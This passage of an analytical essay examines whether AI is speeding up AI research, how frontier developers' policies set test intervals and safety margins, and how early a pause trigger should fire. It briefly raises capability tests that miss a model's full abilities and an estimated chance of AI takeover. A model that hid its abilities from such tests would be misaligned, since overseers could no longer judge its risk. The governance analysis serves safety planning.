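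These ranges also assume that the forecaster did not choose the breakpoint after seeing where the line bends. The same bias affects the choice of starting year in METR's time-horizon fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* guards against a similar bias in choosing which models to include by preparing the data in four ways. For example, one version keeps only models that set a new record, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

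Unreleased models help because they lengthen the window, and the points at its end influence the slope most. They can also bias the slope if the analyst dates them differently from released models. In the example, suppose growth had stayed at 15 points a year, but the analyst dated the last three of seven models by the end of their training and the others by their release two months later. The fitted slope would be 24% too steep. Counting several versions of one model as separate results would also make the estimate look more precise than it is.

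### One step or a steeper line

A single jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose the index rises steadily by 15 points a year, but one model halfway through the year adds an extra six months of progress at once. A straight line fitted to that year's seven models would have a slope about 1.6 times the old one. A jump worth a little over nine months would double the slope.

Some readers see such a jump in Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* suspects that the gain came from model size. Adding a larger class of model gives a company a single improvement, after which progress continues as before. The commenter points out that Opus 4.7, a later model from Anthropic's smaller Opus class, stayed on the old straight line. But the commenter adds that this evidence is weaker if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's output, because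 Opus might have fallen below the old line without that help.

Mowshowitz doubted that Mythos had brought only a jump, but he concedes on thezvi that this was a valid reading of the public models. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out because they rise more steeply than the old trend line. After a mere jump, later models would lie on a line parallel to the old one.

The trend may have both jumped and become steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The user also noticed that two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and scores that differ from theirs by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. They may be other versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add less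 evidence than two separate models would.

The distinction matters less for the date when capability crosses a danger threshold than for Anthropic's pace-of-progress threshold, which concerns sustained speed. Suppose the danger threshold is 30 points above the score of the last model before the change, a gap that would take two years to close at the old pace.

| What happened | Months until the threshold |
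|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 24 |
| One jump worth six months, then the old pace | 18 |
| The pace doubled, with no jump | 12 |
| The same jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 11 |

Under dprkay's reading, a developer could conclude that it has not met the acceleration threshold even though it has slightly less time than under a plain doubling. A policy based only on the slope would not account for this.

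### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

The threshold of 2 lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a rough range of belief and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale above the central estimate, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. METR's overall judgement is centred almost exactly on 2, which implies about even odds. Both probabilities are high enough to trigger a precautionary rule but too low to trigger a rule that requires proof.

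Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version, concludes from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. That is reasonable if "observe or expect" is a low standard, because METR's best estimate is a doubling and it expects no obvious slowdown. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months, although its view of those limits changed several times during the assessment.

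Anthropic has been more cautious. Cotra reports that the company told investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Cotra's and Anthropic's positions differ little. If the company came to expect a doubling, the first condition would hold before any measurement confirmed it.

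The choice of baseline could change the conclusion more than another few months of data would. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the right baseline were 25% higher, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.5 times.

Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Catching up may explain part of the difference, since Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from closing the gap with the leading companies. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work, but it loses that advantage once it leads. The policy concerns Anthropic's own pace, which the 1.4 estimate doesn't directly measure, though the lower figure suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less.

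### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica gives its tentative estimate that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. Suppose the total pace has become A times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase. The pace with AI's contribution alone would then be:

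pace from AI alone = 1 + 0.8 × (A − 1)

If A is 2, the result is 1.8. AI alone would double the pace only if A reached 2.25, which is also inside METR's interval. Whether the second condition holds therefore depends partly on how one reads it. 80% is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling, but the central estimate is too low if AI has to produce the whole doubling.

The attribution is harder to check than the slope, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. But the policy excludes speed-ups from those inputs too, so their analysis is evidence against the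 second condition being met.

Cotra asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute growth did not change, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast to double the total pace. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of two to three.

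Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

When *a* is one half, doubling progress without more experiment compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The result depends heavily on *a*. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the multiples for doubling and tripling would be about 3 and 5 instead of 4 and 9. If it mattered half as much, they would be about 8 and 27.

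In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which seems to match Cotra's figure. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Infobae reports that employees gave them with little effort, and that a gain for one person does not translate into the same gain for the company.

If such a speed-up compounds, with faster research producing models that speed up research further, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This would happen only if the feedback more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas and any shortage of computing power for experiments, which one year of index scores is not enough to establish.

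### OpenAI's figures on real research tasks

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents do in daily work. Their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and OpenAI estimates that their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

The agents' success depends strongly on the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. For broader groups of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Researchers working on GPT-6 Astra said people had supplied most of its key ideas. This fits Kinniment and colleagues' finding that, in METR's new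 tasks, judgement lagged behind performance on work that a computer can check.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. If agents took over 46% of all research work without using any human time, and people did the rest at their old speed, output per person would rise by a factor of only 1.85. However, an agent that fails to finish a task alone may still save a person most of the effort, and it may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. At Anthropic, too, METR heard that the speed-up came mainly from assistance rather than fully autonomous work. The rate of unaided success can therefore understate AI's contribution by an unknown amount.

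iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% difference doesn't establish that progress accelerated, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Still, it gives no sign that the pace has doubled, even though OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October.

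### Naam's objection and the growth rate behind it

Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate AI's ability to do real work. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

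Much of the gap in level arises because METR's task lengths reflect newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that ratio leaves a factor of about 2 to 7. A fixed gap does not affect an acceleration threshold, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the growth rate.

The widening gap is the more serious challenge, since it suggests that real ability grows more slowly than the scores. OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check. The following horizons come from placing the groups at the geometric midpoints of their time ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through both points.

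| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The same results show fast growth at 50% success and almost none at 80%. The October curve is flatter because the agents improved more on longer tasks. So Naam's slow trend and METR's faster one can both be real.

The 80% figures are fragile because they depend on extending the curve far below two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been worse, at 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have come out at about 36 minutes. Naam has OpenAI's fuller monthly series to work from, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, a problem that affects both sets of figures. Success rates would overstate the growth in ability if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents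 usually fail, and understate it if they handed over harder work as the models improved.

The trend at 50% success is probably more relevant to Anthropic's threshold. A researcher who can check results with little effort benefits from an agent that fails half the time, so research could speed up while agents are still too unreliable to work alone. Naam's evidence is stronger against forecasts of fully automated research, where no person would catch the failures.

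## Safety margins and test intervals in published rules

Developers test their models at intervals, so a model can cross a danger threshold between two tests. The risk grows if AI speeds up research, because capabilities then improve more between tests. A written rule can allow for this by limiting the gap between tests and placing a warning test some margin below the danger threshold. Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The earliest policies set these gaps and margins partly as multiples of computing power. Later versions leave more to the developer's judgement, while the EU's code of practice requires a margin that allows for uncertainty.

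### Fixed multiples of effective compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured growth between tests in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to set its warning tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

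Anthropic made this sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled and is only a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the danger threshold. Staff have to finish testing before further training closes that gap.

If a model triggered a warning test and the stronger security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. It could resume training without those measures only if the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the threshold. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and consider deleting them. Staff also had to forecast each model's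 capabilities before training to inform managers, but the forecasts did not trigger any action.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used effective compute to set test intervals. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also required tighter security if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the High level, so a forecast alone could set off a safeguard. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every six-fold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind promised early-warning tests with an adequate buffer but did not specify its size. By Anthropic's reasoning, the buffer would have had to be larger than the six-fold interval between tests.

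### What a six-fold buffer is worth in months

A developer that needs months to build safeguards has to know how long a compute buffer lasts:

months = 12 × log(buffer) / log(growth in effective compute per year)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a rough growth rate for leading models between 2018 and 2024. Each year, training computation grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. At that rate, the sixfold buffer lasts 6.0 months. The fourfold interval takes 4.7 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks.

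The buffer shrinks when progress per unit of computation speeds up, even if developers add computing power no faster than before. In the second row of the table, the gains from algorithms and from later improvements come twice as fast. In the third row, computing power also grows twice as fast. The last two columns show how much of the buffer remains if the developer tests only at fixed time intervals and a model fell just short of the warning level at the previous test.

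| Growth in effective compute per year | Six-fold buffer lasts | Left after a 3-month gap | Left after a 6-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | almost nothing |
| About 300-fold | 3.8 months | 0.8 months | none, crossed 2.2 months earlier |
| About 1,200-fold | 3.0 months | almost nothing | none, crossed 3 months earlier |

A test interval stated in effective compute gets shorter in calendar time when growth speeds up. At 300-fold annual growth, effective compute quadruples in 2.9 months, compared with 4.7 months at 35-fold growth, so the next test still comes before the model can use up the whole buffer. This works only if the developer counts algorithmic gains. Raw computation growing 4.2-fold a year takes 11.6 months to quadruple, almost twice as long as the buffer lasts when effective compute grows 35-fold a year.

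Even if the interval is measured correctly, the developer can have less time to prepare. In the same example, the final 1.5-fold increase takes less than four weeks instead of six, but hiring security staff and rebuilding computer systems may take just as long as before.

The conversion from computation to time also changes within a single training run. Suppose a run uses the same computing power every day for 120 days and would reach the danger threshold on the last day. It reaches one-sixth of its total computation on day 20, so a warning then would leave 100 days. If a test just before day 20 finds the model slightly below the warning level, the next test comes at four times that computation, around day 80, when 40 days remain.

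### Why Anthropic dropped the number

The 2024 version of the policy removed the six-fold buffer because, Anthropic explained, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. To place a test six-fold below a danger threshold, a developer has to know how the dangerous ability grows with compute at levels no model has reached. Research on emergent abilities supports Anthropic's explanation. Snell, Wallace and colleagues could sometimes predict a new ability in a model with up to four times the compute, less than the six-fold buffer required. Outsiders could not check the buffer either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* could only guess that six-fold was the distance between the company's "yellow line" tests and its "red line" capabilities.

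Under the new rule, Anthropic would run a full assessment when a model's improvement on automated tests matched what a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar gains had accumulated. The company had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. But growth of 35-fold a year is 5.9-fold over six months, so the longer interval alone would have used up almost all of the old buffer. Anthropic also allowed about a month to complete an assessment.

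Anthropic replaced the buffer with a burden of proof. It had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for improvements others might make after stealing or fine-tuning it. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Staff also had to estimate informally how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. The burden of proof is precautionary, so safeguards apply earlier when the evidence that a model is below the threshold is weaker.

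It also gives the company more discretion. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong post, objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and asked it to commit to at least one every six months. In the discussion, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy conceded that its tests had fallen significantly short of drawing out the models' full abilities, but added that the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have shown a crossing. A wide margin helps guard against this kind of error, but Anthropic had stopped stating how wide the margin had to be.

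### Version 3 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the version revised that July contains no compute buffer and no fixed interval between tests. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest one can be seven months out of date just before the next appears. Effective compute would grow eightfold in that time at the old rate.

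Two rules shorten that gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. However, the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a model could gain the ability weeks or months before the 30 days begin.

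The pause pledge changed more. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. The 2024 version narrowed this commitment. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. Both versions had exceptions, and the 2024 policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

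Version 3 promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
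| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |

Anthropic defends the change with a collective-action argument. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind. It is weaker for a threat such as theft of the company's own model, because a pause would remove some of that danger regardless of what others did.

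The new conditions also add a source of uncertainty unrelated to capability scores. For either promise to apply, Anthropic has to know how strong its competitors' unreleased models are or how well those companies control them, so secrecy elsewhere in the industry makes a promised pause less likely. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so, but it is not obliged to.

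In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. The group worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In a list of complaints that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, Nathan Calvin says version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both readings fit the text. Dropping a promise that a company would break under pressure loses little protection, but a replacement that lapses when rivals are close gives none in the race that many people fear most.

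In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training and that no incident prompted the delay. The delay is at least six weeks, about as long as the final factor of 1.5 in the 2023 buffer would have lasted.

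In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. The November delay shows that a developer can act without a binding trigger. But outsiders could not have planned on the delay, because they could not have predicted its start or length from any published measurement.

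### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind and release tests at OpenAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision also dropped fixed intervals, replacing the six-fold and three-month figures with a general intention to test its strongest models regularly. Each early-warning test has an alert threshold, a score meant to show that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. The September 2025 version kept the alert thresholds.

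An alert threshold ties the safety margin to the test interval, as it should. If capability doubles every four months and the next test is four months away, the alert has to come at half the critical level or lower. If the doubling time falls to two months, it has to come at a quarter or lower. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber capability and that later revisions might reach the critical level within months. It started a response plan before any model had reached that level. But Google's policy gives no formula for the alert score, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google has allowed for a faster trend.

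OpenAI's April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework dropped the rule about doubling effective compute. It ties tests mainly to releases, wider use inside the company and unexpectedly large gains in capability. If scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, experts examine it more closely. The framework sets no numerical margin and does not require a forecast of the crossing date. The margin in OpenAI's "cannot rule out" decision on Astra therefore came from the company's own judgement.

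### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most explicit requirements on uncertainty. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to divide each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

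Signatories must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take three things into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the poor record of similar assessments
- safeguards that may fail, for instance because users get around them

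The reference to past accuracy is unusual and valuable. AISI's revision moved the example crossing date for cyber capability by 13 months. After a revision like that, a developer would have good reason to add more than a year to its next range.

The Code does not specify how wide the range must be or what probability it should cover. In METR's data, the choice of models alone moves the date for month-long tasks by almost 18 months, so a signatory could submit a narrow range around either the earliest or the latest date and list the choice of models among its assumptions. This would formally meet the requirement but hide most of the uncertainty. Each estimate also covers only the signatory's own models, a limitation it shares with METR's bound for OpenAI.

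The estimates can also go out of date. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Between reviews, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. A company that picks widely spaced trigger points gets little warning that its estimate has failed.

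The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public can see little of how they have responded. Published company policies are a poor guide to this. Anthropic, for example, says it handles legal requirements that go beyond its own policy in separate documents. Its own policy requires neither a crossing date nor a numerical margin. Calvin calls Anthropic's separate compliance framework weaker than its main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, which would be a serious gap if he is right.

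### Fixed numbers or measured uncertainty

The rules differ most in what happens when a developer becomes less sure of its measurements.

| Rule | Gap between tests | Margin | Effect of greater uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold compute and 3 months | Six-fold compute | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Six-fold compute and 3 months of fine-tuning | Adequate, no size given | None on the gap |
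| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold compute or 6 months | Judged case by case | Safeguards apply sooner |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular, no number | Alert threshold | Google may adjust it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Tied mainly to releases | None stated | Left to judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None fixed, reports every 3–6 months | None stated | Left to judgement |
| EU Code, 2025 | Trigger points chosen by the signatory | Must allow for uncertainty | Margin should widen |

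A fixed number has practical advantages. Staff know before a test what each result will require them to do, and a company under commercial pressure can't argue afterwards that a smaller margin would do. An auditor can check whether a test took place on time without judging statistics. A fixed number is also useful when a developer has too few past forecasts to measure their typical error.

However, the right buffer size changes as models and tests change. If the old growth rate still applied, the six-fold buffer would equal six months of growth, or one and a half doublings of a time horizon that doubles every four months. That would cover an estimate that was too low by a factor of up to 2.9, which includes METR's usual error of a factor of two. But the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, equal to almost ten months of growth. The same buffer could therefore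 be longer than necessary for a well-measured model and far too short for one too capable for its tests to measure well.

A margin based on measured uncertainty would handle both cases, but it depends on an honest estimate of the error, which the developer usually makes itself. It would also need an allowance, set by judgement, for changes that can't be predicted from earlier data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

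The case for a fixed number is stronger for test intervals than for safety margins. The main danger with intervals is that a busy company postpones the tests, and an outsider can easily check a fixed date. The margin has to absorb errors that differ greatly from one model to the next, so there is a stronger case for basing it on measured uncertainty. None of these rules combines a firm limit on the time between tests with a margin calculated from published error estimates. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closest, with a maximum interval and a burden of proof that increased as the evidence got weaker, but it lasted only until February 2026.

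## Calculating how early a pause trigger should fire

A developer needs a formula to base its safety margin on measured uncertainty, but none of the published rules contains one. The formula has three inputs: a range of possible crossing times, the lead time, and a judgement about how much worse it is to act too late than too early.

### The cost-ratio rule

The last safe firing date is the crossing time minus the lead time. If the trigger fires after that date, models cross the danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. If it fires earlier, the developer gives up progress it could have made safely. Nobody knows the crossing time in advance, so the developer has to choose a date without knowing whether it is too early or too late.

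Suppose each month too early costs a and each month too late costs b, and let p be the probability that the last safe date has already passed. Waiting saves a per month if the date is still ahead and costs b per month if it has passed. Waiting is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × a is larger than p × b, so the expected cost is lowest if the trigger fires when

p = a / (a + b)

If firing too late is as bad as firing too early, the trigger should fire when p reaches 50%. If firing too late is four times as bad, it should fire at 20%, and if 19 times as bad, at 5%. The developer only has to estimate this ratio, not how bad each mistake is on its own. METR left a 2.5% chance above its six-month bound for OpenAI, which by the same formula would be the right threshold if firing too late were 39 times as bad.

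In the invented example from the start, the best model has a measured horizon of 10 hours and the danger threshold is 160 hours, four doublings away. Suppose the doubling time is 4 months with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.8 months. Suppose also that the measured level has a standard deviation of half a doubling, which matches METR's usual error bars of about a factor of two. The error in the growth rate applies to all four doublings, so it contributes 3.2 months. The error in level contributes 2 months. If the two are independent, they combine as

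√(3.2² + 2²) ≈ 3.8 months

The median crossing time is 16 months away. With a 6-month lead time, the median last safe date is 10 months away, with the same standard deviation of 3.8 months. If the errors follow a bell curve, the firing dates are as follows.

| Cost of a late month to an early month | Fire when p reaches | Month | Measured horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 10.0 | 57 h |
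| 4:1 | 20% | 6.8 | 33 h |
| 19:1 | 5% | 3.8 | 19 h |

At a 19:1 ratio, the developer has to stop while its best model's measured horizon is still less than an eighth of the danger threshold. Stopping this early has a lower expected loss than the alternatives. If each month of stopping too early counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 7.8 for firing at month 3.8, 10.1 for firing today, and 30 for waiting until the median date.

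The developer may also have the cost ratio wrong. Assuming 19:1 when the true ratio is 4:1 does as much harm as 1.3 unnecessary months of pause, while assuming 4:1 when the true ratio is 19:1 does as much harm as 3.9 such months. A developer that can't choose between the two ratios therefore has some reason to use the higher one.

Gaps between tests mean the developer has to aim for an even earlier date. If the trigger depends on a test result and the tests are three months apart, the developer may find out up to three months late that a model has met the condition. To be sure the trigger fires by month 3.8, the developer has to aim for month 0.8.

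### Curve shape and new data

The bell curve assumes that the present growth rate continues, and allows only for error in measuring that rate. Suppose there is also a small chance that the pace doubles today and stays doubled. If that happened, the crossing would be about 8 months away and the last safe date only about 2 months away.

| Chance that the pace doubles | Fire at 1:1 | Fire at 4:1 | Fire at 19:1 |
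|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 10% | 9.5 months | 5.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 20% | 8.8 months | 3.7 months | 0.6 months |

A 10% chance of faster growth barely changes the median, but it moves the 19:1 date more than two months earlier. That date depends on the early tail of the forecast, which is where the chance of faster growth adds most of its probability. A developer that publishes only a central estimate therefore leaves out the early tail, the part of the forecast that matters most for the trigger.

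A pause trigger set at the 5th percentile is meant to catch unlikely speedups, which do happen. According to thezvi, progress sped up in 2026 in ways that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given about a 4% chance. One such event doesn't show that his range was too narrow.

Better data can let the trigger fire later. At 19:1, halving the error in level moves the firing date from month 3.8 to 4.5, and halving the error in the growth rate moves it to 5.8. Doing both moves it to 6.9, which allows about three more months of development. At 1:1, better data don't change the firing date if the median stays the same.

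New data can also move the whole range. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, had expected an AI system able to take over AI research to arrive in about 2030. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, his median moved to 2027. Thezvi thinks many forecasters should have updated months earlier, because the assessment mostly confirmed what the companies had been reporting. That three-year shift is far larger than any of the improvements in the example, so the developer should recalculate the firing date after every important result, including results from other companies.

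### A date, a level or a probability

A developer can write the trigger as a date, as a measured level of capability, or as a probability.

A date trigger is the easiest to check, and it works even if the tests fail. But it stays fixed if growth speeds up, while a level trigger fires sooner. When a level trigger fires, fewer doublings remain before the danger threshold, so an error in the growth rate matters less and the developer can wait a little longer. In the example, a date trigger at month 3.8 and a level trigger of 24 hours each have a 5% chance of firing too late, but on trend the models reach 24 hours only after five months.

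If the pace doubles today, the date trigger fires almost two months too late and the level trigger about two weeks too late. The level trigger is still late because the doublings that remain after it fires take half as long.

A level trigger depends on reliable, frequent tests. METR treated horizons above 16 hours as unreliable until it added longer tasks in November 2026, so a 24-hour trigger would have relied on unreliable measurements before then. If tests are three months apart, the trigger has to be lower, at about 12 hours, to keep the chance of firing late at 5%. The current model's horizon is 10 hours, and the trend would reach 12 hours in a month.

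A probability trigger fires when the estimated chance of being too late reaches a stated figure. The estimate can use evidence that test scores don't contain, such as a planned increase in computing power or an unpublished breakthrough. But the developer makes the estimate, and can always find a reason to put it just below the stated figure. Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that promises to pause if competitors do have a similar problem, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do.

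The developer could use the probability to calculate the level and publish both. It could also set a date on which it must pause unless it has completed a new test. Outsiders could then check the level, and the developer could not avoid the trigger by postponing the test.

### When the harm is irreversible

A fixed cost per month suits harm that accumulates, such as criminals using a cyber tool before defenders are ready. It doesn't suit a catastrophe that happens once and that nobody can undo. Suppose being late at all causes a loss H, however short the delay. Waiting another month still saves a, but now it risks the whole of H. The trigger should fire when

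chance that the last safe date passes in the coming month, if it has not passed already = a / H

In the table, H is the number of months of unnecessary pause that would be as bad as the catastrophe.

| Loss from being late | Month to fire | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months of pause | 5.1 | 10% |
| 100 months | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 months | 1.6 months ago | 0.1% |

Unlike the cost-ratio rule, this rule doesn't set the trigger at a fixed percentile, and if the loss is large enough, the trigger should already have fired. The dates in the lower rows depend on the far end of the bell curve, and a handful of models provides almost no evidence about that part of the curve.

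If pausing late leads to catastrophe only some of the time, H is the loss multiplied by that probability, which nobody can measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks an AI takeover would be roughly 50% likely if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But he stresses that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports such a number, so it can only be an opinion.

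Firing early may also do lasting damage. In *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, Holden Karnofsky considers a temporary ban on large training runs that still lets researchers improve algorithms and companies build more hardware. If the ban then ends because people feel its advocates "cried wolf", progress could be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had been no ban. Let K be the one-off loss the developer suffers from such damage if it fires too early. The trigger should then fire when the monthly chance equals a / (H − K). If H is 100 months and K is 50, the date moves from month 1.7 to month 3.0. If K is as large as H, firing early no longer makes sense.

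Writers disagree about how large K might be. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the harm from stopping AI too much to be tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She sees little risk that people would fail to restart something so valuable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter (a long collapse in funding), and humanity might then never build superintelligence.

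Wolajacy's argument supports a weaker conclusion, because even if it is right, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would still push AI forward in the long run. An AI winter would also follow a well-timed pause as easily as an early one, so the risk of a winter is mainly a reason to doubt pauses in general. The risk of losing credibility, by contrast, is a reason to fire the trigger later.

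### How nuclear plants set a trip point

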